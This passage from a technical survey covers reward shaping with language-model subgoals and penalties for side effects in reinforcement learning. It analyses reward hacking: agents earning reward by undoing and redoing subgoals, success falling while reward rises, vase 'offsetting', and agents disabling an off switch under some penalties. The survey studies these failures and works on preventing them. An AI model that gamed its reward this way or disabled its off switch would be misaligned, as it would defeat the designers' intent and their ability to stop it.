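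On the shelf, however, the same term would reward the manager for every swap. Kreidieh and colleagues used λ between 0.005 and 0.02. If a completed subgoal earned the worker 1, a manager with λ = 0.01 would need 100 swaps to match one unit of real reward. A small λ slows the exploit, but the reward from swaps still accumulates over a long run.

### A potential that depends on the subgoal

Many controllers reward progress towards the active subgoal as well as its completion. Potential-based shaping looks like a safe way to do this, since it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the potential now has to depend on the subgoal. Let Φ(s, g) measure how close state s is to subgoal g. After a step from s to s′, the controller may also replace g with a new subgoal g′. This leaves two ways to write the shaping reward:

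F_old = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

F_new = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The two are equal until the subgoal changes. Suppose the robot takes two steps to swap the books and the plant, and the potential is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on its progress. When the potential reaches 1, the controller switches to the other subgoal, for which the robot has made no progress. Without discounting, two rounds give the following rewards.

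| Step | Subgoal | Φ before | Φ after, old subgoal | Φ after, next subgoal | F_old | F_new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Books | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Books, then plant | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Plant | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Plant, then books | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | | 2 | 0 |

With F_new, each step subtracts exactly the potential that the step before it added. With F_old, the potential drops from 1 to 0 between two steps, and no reward covers the drop. Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of F_old is

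γᵀΦ(s_T, g_T) − Φ(s₀, g₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁)]

With F_new, only the first two terms would remain. Steps on which the subgoal stays the same add nothing to the final sum. Each switch adds the old subgoal's potential minus the new one's, both evaluated in the same state. On the shelf this difference is 1 − 0, so each switch adds 1 before discounting. The agent's actions help determine when switches happen, so it can use them to raise the total.

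With F_new, the robot loses 0.5 when it completes a subgoal, because the next one starts from zero. This does no harm to the total, but an agent that learns from one step at a time may be slow to learn that completing subgoals is useful. A better potential adds the number of subgoals that are currently complete to the progress on the active one. Completing the books then raises the potential from 0.5 to 1. If the robot takes the books down at step 3, the four rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 1, as in the version that penalizes every loss. The number of complete subgoals has to be computed from the current state of the shelf. A running count of completions would never go down, and the robot could raise it by swapping.

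### A proof that leaves out the switch

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses F_old. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a list of subgoals. The agent works through the list, and the language model scores its progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. This score, multiplied by a constant, is the potential. The paper's central claim is that shaping with this potential never changes which policies are optimal, however wrong the scores are and whatever rule switches the subgoals.

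The proof applies the original shaping theorem to pairs of a state and a subgoal. According to the proof, the shaping rewards telescope, leaving −Φ(s₀, g₀) and a remainder that shrinks to zero. The theorem applies to such pairs only if the potential after a step is that of the next pair, (s′, g′). The paper's formula uses (s′, g) instead, so the sum telescopes only if the subgoal never changes.

The claim can fail even with a single switch. Suppose an agent can go left or right and then stays where it is forever. Going left completes the first of two subgoals and earns no true reward. Going right completes neither subgoal but earns a true reward of 0.5. The score is 1 if the current subgoal is complete and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9.

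| Choice | True return | Shaping without a switch | F_old with a switch | F_new with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the controller doesn't switch subgoals, an agent that goes left gains 0.9 on the first step and then loses 0.1 on every later step for standing still, until the losses exactly cancel the gain. If the controller moves on to the second subgoal, the agent avoids those losses. Going left then returns 0.9 under F_old, compared with 0.5 for going right, although going right is better under the true reward. The scores in this example are entirely accurate, so a better language model would not help.

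Hounwanou and colleagues report a numerical check that describes no change of subgoal. It compares four potentials in a three-state environment, and the best policy is the same under all four. One result shows a gap that Grześ pointed out for ordinary shaping. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return falls from 0.9 to 0.71. The run ends after two steps, and the final state's potential still adds 0.81 to the return. Without that remainder, the return would have fallen to −0.1.

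Their training experiment doesn't test the claim either. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers turned the shaping off because it would have required about two language model calls per step. The controller also didn't advance past the first subgoal in any of the three training runs, because the language model's wording didn't match the phrases the completion test recognised. The agent with the planner succeeded in 9.3 per cent of runs and the one without it in 28.1 per cent, after far less training than the task normally needs.

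The practical effect of the error depends on the plans. The algorithm only moves forward through a list, so a robot with a fixed list can't swap the books and the plant forever. But the algorithm also replans at regular intervals and after failures. If the books are on the floor at that point, the planner may well list them again.

The language model in the experiments also wrote long plans, averaging 8 subgoals per task on 20 test tasks, compared with about 3.6 in a person's plans. Many of the extra subgoals were small movements, such as turning to face a wall. The agent undoes such a subgoal the next time it turns, but under F_old it keeps the reward.

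A small fix is for the controller to update the subgoal first and then compute the shaping reward with the new subgoal. If the controller also sets the potential to zero in final states, shaping does not change how policies rank, as in the original theorem.

### Reading the subgoal from the state

Two other systems of 2026 avoid the problem by letting the state alone determine the active subgoal. In Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, a language model writes a short program before training starts. One function in it, Ψ(s), returns the current subtask for any state, and another, Φ(s), returns the overall progress. The agent receives

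γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and a bonus for completing the task. If the agent drops an object it was carrying, Ψ returns the earlier subtask, and a progress function that reflects this falls. This is F_new with g = Ψ(s) and g′ = Ψ(s′), so the rewards telescope across subtasks. The language model may still write a poor progress function, but its mistakes can't create a reward cycle.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, with five training runs per setting. In two of the harder tasks, it succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15 per cent. They also trained a version that received Φ(s′) as its reward instead of the change in Φ. Its success rate rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

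That is a measured case of reward hacking in an agent with subtasks, though the agent probably didn't do it by undoing them. Zhang and colleagues say only that some failed runs received a high reward. Such an agent may collect more reward by waiting near the end of the task than by finishing it, like the Sokoban team that was rewarded every turn for the share of boxes on targets.

Repeated completion might have appeared in the comparison method that received a reward for completing subtasks. Zhang and colleagues report that this method learned more slowly, but their results measure success, not how often an agent lost a finished subtask.

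Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, train agents offline, that is, from a fixed set of recorded runs. A language model divides the task into K ordered stages and writes a function that assigns a stage k to every state. The potential at step t of a run that may last T steps is

Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k)

It falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage. For example, suppose T is 100 and γ is 0.99, the values Gu and colleagues used for their two grid tasks. An agent that moves from stage 1 to stage 2 at step 50 receives a shaping reward of 0.248. If it falls back to stage 1 on the next step, it receives −0.260. Discounted to step 50, the two rewards add up to −0.0097, the same as the agent would have received for staying in stage 1 for both steps, so it gains nothing by going back and forth instead of waiting.

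However, the potential does not return to zero at the end of a run. It is zero at step 0, so a run that times out in stage k has a total shaping reward of −γᵀ/k. With the same values, this is −0.37 in stage 1 and −0.09 in stage 4. Shaping therefore favours an agent that fails in a later stage over one that fails in an earlier stage, which may occasionally lead it to favour a policy with a lower chance of reaching the goal. The agent can gain this advantage only once per run.

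Gu and colleagues tested STO-RL on four navigation tasks. On the two small grids, every method found the shortest route, and STO-RL needed the fewest training iterations. In the simpler of two mazes with continuous movement, STO-RL reached the goal in 68 per cent of trials, compared with 47 per cent for the best alternative. In the harder maze, it reached the goal in 55 per cent of trials, while a method that imitated the recorded runs reached it in 58 per cent but took longer routes. They also tried stage lists from four language models, and lists that led partly into dead ends still worked reasonably well.

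These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when an agent undoes a subgoal. They report success rates and route lengths, and none of them compares STO-RL with a version that lets the agent keep the reward for a stage after falling back. Offline learning is also a weak test for such exploits, since the agent can't try a loop that is missing from the recordings.

### Taking the bonuses back after success

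The current state doesn't show whether some subtasks, such as reaching the racing boat's checkpoints, have been completed. For such tasks, *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) uses a controller that gives a small bonus λ for each completed subtask and has three ways of limiting the damage this bonus can do. The paper cites the circling bicycle as the behaviour to avoid.

First, each subtask earns its bonus only once per run, which rules out endless swapping. Second, if the agent completes the whole task, the controller subtracts all the bonuses again at the final step. The subtraction allows for discounting. For bonuses at steps t in a run that succeeds at step N, it is

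Σ γᵗ⁻ᴺλ

Suppose λ is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the agent receives bonuses at steps 5 and 12 and succeeds at step 20. The controller then subtracts 0.225, slightly more than the 0.2 it gave, because the agent discounts the later subtraction more heavily. A successful run therefore has the same return it would have had without bonuses, so the agent gains nothing from completing unnecessary subtasks on its way to the goal.

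Unsuccessful runs keep their bonuses, since an agent that never succeeds would otherwise get no feedback. The third measure makes sure that these bonuses are worth less than success. If a run can last H steps, a success at the last moment earns r_H, and there are m different subtasks, the bonus has to satisfy

λ < γᴴr_H / m

In one of the paper's tasks, H is 128, m is 36, and succeeding at the last step gives a reward of 2. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.015. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that a designer who knows more about the task can raise the limit. If an optimal agent needs at most 20 steps, the reward for success is at least 17.2 and the limit rises to 0.39.

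The proof that the optimal policies stay the same compares a run that succeeds with a run that fails. This works when the best policy is certain to succeed, but it can fail when success depends on chance. Suppose success is worth 1 and a failed run can collect bonuses worth 0.5 in total, which the limit allows. A policy that succeeds half the time and earns no bonuses when it fails has an expected return of 0.5. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time and collects all the bonuses when it fails has a higher expected return, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, despite being less reliable. Subtracting the bonuses from failed runs as well would prevent this, but it would also remove the feedback they provide.

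Mirchandani and colleagues trained agents to follow instructions such as putting a ball next to a key in another room. ELLA learned faster than two comparison methods on most of the six types of task. It made no difference where the subtasks were about as hard as the task itself, and little difference where there were more than a million possible instructions. The paper tests how well the program that detects completed subtasks has to work, but it does not test removing the once-only rule or the subtraction, so it is unknown whether the agents would have collected bonuses repeatedly without them.

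### Looking for undone subgoals

There is little evidence that trained agents use the swapping exploit. The arithmetic shows that it increases reward, and Dietterich found a similar problem while debugging his subtasks, but none of the systems from 2021 and 2026 comes with a count of finished subgoals that the agent later undid. Where a program can check each subgoal, the designer could easily get this count by running every check at every step, not only the active subgoal's, and recording each change from complete to incomplete.

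Some researchers rule out the problem by assumption. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) includes the formal condition that a subgoal's variable stays 1 once it becomes 1. This suits a record of what an agent has ever achieved, but not the current state of a shelf, since items placed on it can later be removed.

*HIPIF* (2026), a method for language-model agents that set their own subgoals, penalises repeated pairs of action and observation under the same subgoal. It does this to prevent loops, a common failure in which the agent repeats an action, gets the same observation and makes no progress. The penalty would miss a robot that swaps books and plants if each switch counts as a new subgoal, because the robot repeats nothing and makes steady progress within each subgoal.

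*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses the risk that an agent will rerun the same test several times to make it look as if it has repeatedly attempted a repair. It adds a reward component that is −1 for a step with a suspicious pattern, such as a repeated command, and 0 otherwise. Because this component is never positive, an agent can't collect a reward from it. A controller for the shelf could use the same form, with −1 whenever any finished subgoal comes undone, whichever subgoal is active, so that each swap would earn 1 and lose 1.

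## A vase on a conveyor belt and penalties for side effects

A controller can penalize its agent for undoing any finished subgoal, as the Sokoban reward penalizes pushing a box off its target. Both penalties require the designer to list what the agent should leave alone. But a robot that carries a box across a room might also break a vase, scratch the floor or let the cat out, and its designer will not think to list everything. A side effect is a change the agent makes to something other than what it is currently rewarded for changing. Researchers have tried to penalize side effects in general, without listing each one. A badly chosen penalty gives the agent a reason to undo its own task.

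### Task reward minus impact

An agent in a hurry should walk around a vase that stands in its way, but an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase and rule out the omelette, however much the omelette was worth. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

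r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward and s′ is a baseline state, which represents the world without side effects from the agent. The deviation d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the total penalty for breaking something is 5. The agent takes the detour around the vase if the lost time reduces its reward by 2, and it breaks the eggs if the omelette is worth 20.

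Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a reward function with an explicit term for low impact, learned partly from human preferences, might also be easier for people to interpret.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works if only the agent changes the world. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the sushi reaches the end, the person eats it, which is irreversible. The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the eaten sushi, so the agent may take the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

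The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start of the run. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

The stepwise inaction baseline keeps everything the agent did before its last action and replaces only that action with doing nothing. This isolates the effect of a single action, and each new action gets a new comparison.

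The designer also has to choose a measure of deviation. An obvious one is unreachability, or how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state:

d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

If the quickest route to the baseline takes N steps, the reachability R is γᵣᴺ, where γᵣ is a separate discount factor. With γᵣ = 0.99, a baseline five steps away gives a deviation of about 0.05, and an unreachable one gives 1. With γᵣ = 1, the agent receives no penalty for a change it can reverse.

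### What the agent gains by putting the vase back

Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on the belt instead of the sushi. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. Each run lasts 20 steps.

Suppose the vase breaks at step 4 if nobody touches it. The agent can take it off the belt at step 1 and either leave it off or put it back at step 5, in which case it breaks at step 8. Let β be 10, and let every reversible difference from the baseline count as five steps away. The penalty is then 0.5 per step for a reversible difference and 10 per step for an irreversible one. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

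| Policy | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −171.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the vase off and leave it | 40 | 40 | 49.5 |
| Take it off, then put it back | −83.5 | 46.5 | 39.8 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent earns the most by saving the vase and then letting it break. It receives the reward of 50 at step 1 whatever it does later. Without the agent, the vase would be broken from step 4 onwards, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. An agent that leaves the vase off the belt loses 0.5 at each of the 20 steps, while one that puts it back loses 0.5 at only seven steps, because its world matches the baseline from step 8. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

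No choice of β fixes this problem. The total penalty is β if the agent leaves the vase off the belt and 0.35β if it puts the vase back, so putting it back earns more for any β above zero. When β is above 50, leaving the vase off earns less than doing nothing, and the agent rescues it only in order to put it back. When β is above about 143, the agent doesn't touch the vase.

In the vase example, the agent has to undo its work only once to escape a penalty, whereas in Sokoban without a penalty, an agent undoes its work to earn the same reward again.

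Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 when it takes the vase off the belt. At the next step, the baseline already has the vase off the belt, so leaving it there brings no further penalty. If the agent puts the vase back, it receives another penalty because this counts as a new change.

That payment has to take delayed effects into account. When the agent sets the vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, it would also have broken if the agent had done nothing on the last step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both worlds run on without further action and compare them along the way, in what they call inaction rollouts:

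d = 1 − (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ R(sₜ₊ₖ; s′ₜ₊ₖ)

where the sum runs over all future steps k. In the example, the vase breaks in one rollout and stays whole in the other. With γ = 0.99, the agent pays about 9.7 for putting it back, compared with 0.5 if the penalty considered only the present.

### One vase or a hundred

Unreachability reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, and no choice of baseline fixes this weakness. Once the agent has broken one vase, breaking another ninety-nine adds no penalty, as long as the first vase is still intact in the baseline.

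A grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows the problem. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. But pushing it back would leave the agent on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state on either route. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

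Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over every state of the environment:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. In the corner, the box can no longer get to any of its other positions, so the agent loses access to more states than if it pushes the box to the right.

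In one of their examples, a room with two vases has four possible states. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, and after breaking both it can reach one. With γᵣ = 1, the deviation from the intact room is 1/2 for one broken vase and 3/4 for two, while unreachability is 1 in both cases.

The same calculation for a larger room gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ after k broken vases. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.001, so relative reachability does little to protect what remains once the agent has done a lot of damage. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and suitable weights could solve this problem too. If only the states with exactly one intact vase counted, every broken vase would add the same amount to the penalty.

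Attainable utility, a related measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of reward functions:

d = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions, and V_r is the highest return the agent could get from a state if r were its reward. Breaking the vase lowers this value for every r that depends on the vase. As written, the measure penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. A designer can make either measure penalize both or only losses.

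### Which combinations passed

Krakovna and colleagues trained table-based Q-learning agents with every combination of baseline and measure for 10,000 runs, using 20 random seeds. They scored the agents by the true reward.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
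| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only if γᵣ = 1 | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only if γᵣ = 1 and only losses count | Pass |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fail or unclear | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Two of the passes have odd explanations. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test because the agent can't reach the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices. Under the inaction baseline, setting γᵣ to 1 prevents offsetting because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and therefore incurs no penalty for the agent to escape.

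An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. The sushi and vase tests so mainly show whether a penalty makes a well-behaved agent worse, and only the box test shows whether it prevents damage. The conditions favoured the penalties. For each one, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best true reward. A designer who can't write down the true reward couldn't choose β this way. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

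In another test, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses in reachability or attainable utility, and left it alone if gains counted too. This complicates the choice of penalty, because for relative reachability with γᵣ = 1, counting only losses was what had prevented offsetting with the vase. Penalizing gains also discourages an agent from improving the world.

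### A door that the agent should close again

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive for offsetting, but sometimes an agent should undo what it has done. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it doesn't close the door, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 10 and closing the door takes one extra step, which costs 1.

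| Choice after opening the door | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it open | −10 | −10 |
| Close it | −1 | −11 |

The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. The agent has already received the penalty, and closing the door doesn't reduce it. Under the inaction baseline, the vase stays whole, and the agent can still avoid the penalty by preventing the accident.

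According to Krakovna and colleagues, whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether that effect is part of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, but taking the vase off the belt was the task itself. A baseline does not distinguish between these two kinds of effect. They propose using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is done, instead of once for completing it, so that the agent has a reason not to undo the task.

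For the vase on the belt, the reward could be 1 for each step on which the vase is intact. With the same penalty as before, leaving the vase off the belt earns 20 − 10 = 10 over the run, putting it back earns 7 − 3.5 = 3.5, and doing nothing earns 3. The agent now does best by keeping the vase off the belt, as long as the reward of 1 per step exceeds the penalty of 0.05β, which requires β to be below 20. The cleaning robot needed the same change, a reward for a clean floor instead of for each act of cleaning.

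### Rewarding the agent for tasks it might get later

The 2020 paper also gives a reason for penalizing side effects. A broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore assume that the agent will get another task in the same environment, and reward it for remaining able to do that task:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) V_i(s)

Each possible future task i is to reach one goal state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. V_i(s) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that goal from s (or the expected value of γᴺ if N is random). D(s) is 1 when the run ends and 1 − γ before that, as if the current task could end at each step with probability 1 − γ.

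This reward makes the agent interfere with the sushi, since it can't do any task that involves the sushi once somebody has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the run. Both agents then try to reach the goal of the future task, and the real one gets its reward only when both have arrived. In an environment without chance, V_i becomes

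γ^max(N, N′)

where N′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the second agent needs five steps. The real agent gets 0.59 if it also needs five, 0.43 if its side effects have raised this to eight, and still only 0.59 if it needs two. If the person has eaten the sushi in the second agent's world, N′ is infinite and the reward for any task with the sushi is zero, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without chance, no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy does.

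They tested the method on five grids. The sushi and box grids came from the earlier experiments. In the third, a vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. The other two were versions of Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The table gives the average number of interferences per run for the sushi grid and side effects per run for the others.

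| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

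The reward for being able to return to the starting state fails here because coins disappear when the agent collects them. The agent loses this reward when it takes the first coin, and then has no reason to be careful. The future-task reward still depends on where the boxes are, even after the agent has taken a coin.

In deterministic environments, the future-task reward with a baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. It therefore also permits offsetting, and protection against offsetting depends entirely on how the designer writes the task reward. None of the five grids tests this, because none includes the vase on the belt or the door.

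### A limit on what caution may cost

With a weighted sum, the agent may give up its task if β is too large. In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by using the largest β that still let the agent complete the task. Multi-objective methods don't need β because they keep side effects as a separate objective.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives the task priority and lets the agent reduce side effects within a slack δ, which is the most that the agent may lose on the task to do so. In an example from the slides of a SafeAI (2021) talk, the best possible cost is 10 and the slack is 5, so the agent may choose any policy with a cost of up to 15. A user can also state the slack as a proportion. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of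 arriving no more than 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, tested the method on a simulated car, among other tasks. Driving one square costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Crossing a puddle at high speed splashes water, which incurs a side-effect penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near. Suppose the route has 20 squares and three puddles, one next to a pedestrian. Without discounting, the slack has the following effect.

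| Slack | Puddles crossed slowly | Task cost | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | The one next to the pedestrian | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | That one and one other | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | All three | 23 | 0 |

With a weighted sum, any β above 0.2 would make the car slow down at every puddle, even on a route with 300 of them. The slack limits the total delay.

Saisubramanian and colleagues find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, first with all actions and then without the ones that cause side effects, and subtracting the first cost from the second. Here the difference is 23 − 20 = 3. If the task is impossible without those actions, the user has to choose a slack. The agent uses the whole slack even for a small benefit, so it might double its extra time to remove the last few points of penalty.

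The agent also needs a rule for individual decisions. In the version that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, an action may lose at most (1 − γ)δ compared with the best action for the task. These losses can't add up to more than δ, because the discounted sum of (1 − γ)δ over an endless run is δ. But the rule is stricter than necessary, since with γ = 0.95 and δ = 3 it forbids any single decision that loses more than 0.15, even if the agent loses nothing elsewhere. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier claim that ignoring the bounds gives up the guarantee but can still work in practice.

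This approach needs no baseline, because the agent learns the side-effect penalty from people or by exploring a simulator. In experiments on 15 by 15 grids, corrections from a person watching the agent were the most efficient form of feedback. Asking about 500 randomly chosen actions also reduced side effects considerably. Demonstrations helped less because they contained no information about places the demonstrator never visited. The agent could not learn to spare a rug if its description of the world left out the type of floor.

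Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared their method with a weighted penalty. The weighted method did poorly when the penalty was learned from feedback. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes matched the best possible result. The researchers had to adapt the weighted method to their setting, so this comparison is weak evidence against weighted sums in general. When they increased the slack from 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated value, side effects tended to decrease and performance on the task changed little.

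Ranking the task first does not by itself prevent offsetting. If the task reward is 50 for taking the vase off the belt and the second objective is to stay close to the inaction baseline, the agent loses no task reward by putting the vase back, so it will do so even with a slack of zero. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which a person could penalize the action that breaks the vase, but they assume that the harm appears immediately after the action. They also restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, where putting the task first makes sense.

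*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends ranked objectives to policies that are trained gradually, such as neural networks. Training first improves the most important objective, then the next one more slowly, while limiting any loss on the first. A multiplier enforces this limit, so the method still contains a weight, but the designer doesn't have to set it because it is adjusted during training. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, apply ranking with slack to agents whose combined actions cause side effects. In two test domains, agents that coordinated caused less harm than agents that did not.

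### A limit on impact

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) also keeps impact as a separate objective. The reward for that objective comes from a potential that the agent computes from the observed state of the environment, without a person having to specify what counts as harm.

One such potential would be minus the number of objects out of place. Without discounting, only the objects still out of place at the end would then count. *All's Well That Ends Well* proves a similar result, that the total size of what it calls distance-impact penalties depends only on the agent's final impact.

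Unlike in potential-based shaping, the designer must not set this potential to zero in final states, or the penalty would not change which policy is best.

Vamplew and colleagues compared several rules for choosing actions with two objectives. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) describes one of these rules as first bringing the impact objective up to a threshold and then maximizing the task reward. Like gating in language-model training, this rule makes one objective a condition for pursuing another. Suppose the agent can choose among three actions and the threshold for impact is −1.

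| Action | Expected task return | Expected impact return | Sum with β = 1 | Sum with β = 2 | Sum with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | −3 | 7 | 4 | −20 |
| Careful route | 7 | −1 | 6 | 5 | −3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold rules out the direct route, and the careful route has the higher task return of the two remaining actions. A weighted sum also selects the careful route only if β is between 1.5 and 7. The agent takes the direct route if β is lower, and waits without ever doing its task if β is higher.

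But a threshold makes the agent sensitive to small errors in its estimates. If it estimates the impact of the careful route at −1.05 instead of −1, that route falls below the threshold, and the agent waits. Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy estimates can interact with such rules in ways that earlier work had not reported. Smith and colleagues report that, during learning, their agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

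Smith and colleagues replace the threshold with a smooth function, which they apply to each objective before adding the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

The function gives large losses far more weight than large gains. The direct route scores −16.7, the careful route 0.36 and waiting 0. If the estimated impact of the careful route varies between −0.95 and −1.05, its score ranges from 0.49 to 0.22, so the agent still takes it. In experiments, this function learned faster than the threshold method of Vamplew and colleagues on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training.

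Thresholds can also fail because thresholded Q-learning cannot account for rewards already received, as *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* points out. Suppose an agent is allowed to break one object per run. After it breaks one, its expected future impact starts again from zero, so the threshold lets it break another. To enforce a limit for the whole run, the agent would have to track past damage.

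*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* studies noisy estimates more closely, though in multi-objective Q-learning generally rather than for side-effect penalties. It compares several versions of the algorithm and several ways of redesigning the reward in an environment where actions have random outcomes. It finds limitations in all these approaches and identifies noisy estimates as a critical cause of unstable learning. The problem therefore extends beyond the low-impact agents in which Vamplew and colleagues noticed it.

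### When doing nothing is a bad baseline

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of side-effect penalties, describes the first results as promising but important problems as unsolved. One problem is the choice of baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes at the next bend. Spilling coffee over the seats is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it under the stepwise baseline. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving, and a designer who has to write a new baseline for every task loses much of the benefit of a general penalty.

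The 2020 paper assumes that the designer supplies a baseline policy to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent is not responsible for accidents it didn't cause. Chance makes this harder. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in one run out of ten. The agent should not stop the person in that run, but it should not break the vase itself in the other nine. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the comparison world should contain the same chance events as the real one. A simulator can do this by repeating its random numbers, but they see no clear way to do it outside a simulator.

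Relative reachability is also hard to scale because its exact form compares all pairs of states. A grid with 25 squares and ten objects that can each be whole or broken has 25,600 states, or about 655 million pairs. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed using a smaller set of representative states. Their later neural network made the method feasible with three boxes, but left an average of one side effect per run. *All's Well That Ends Well* claims that its penalties scale and work with learning methods that have no model of the environment.

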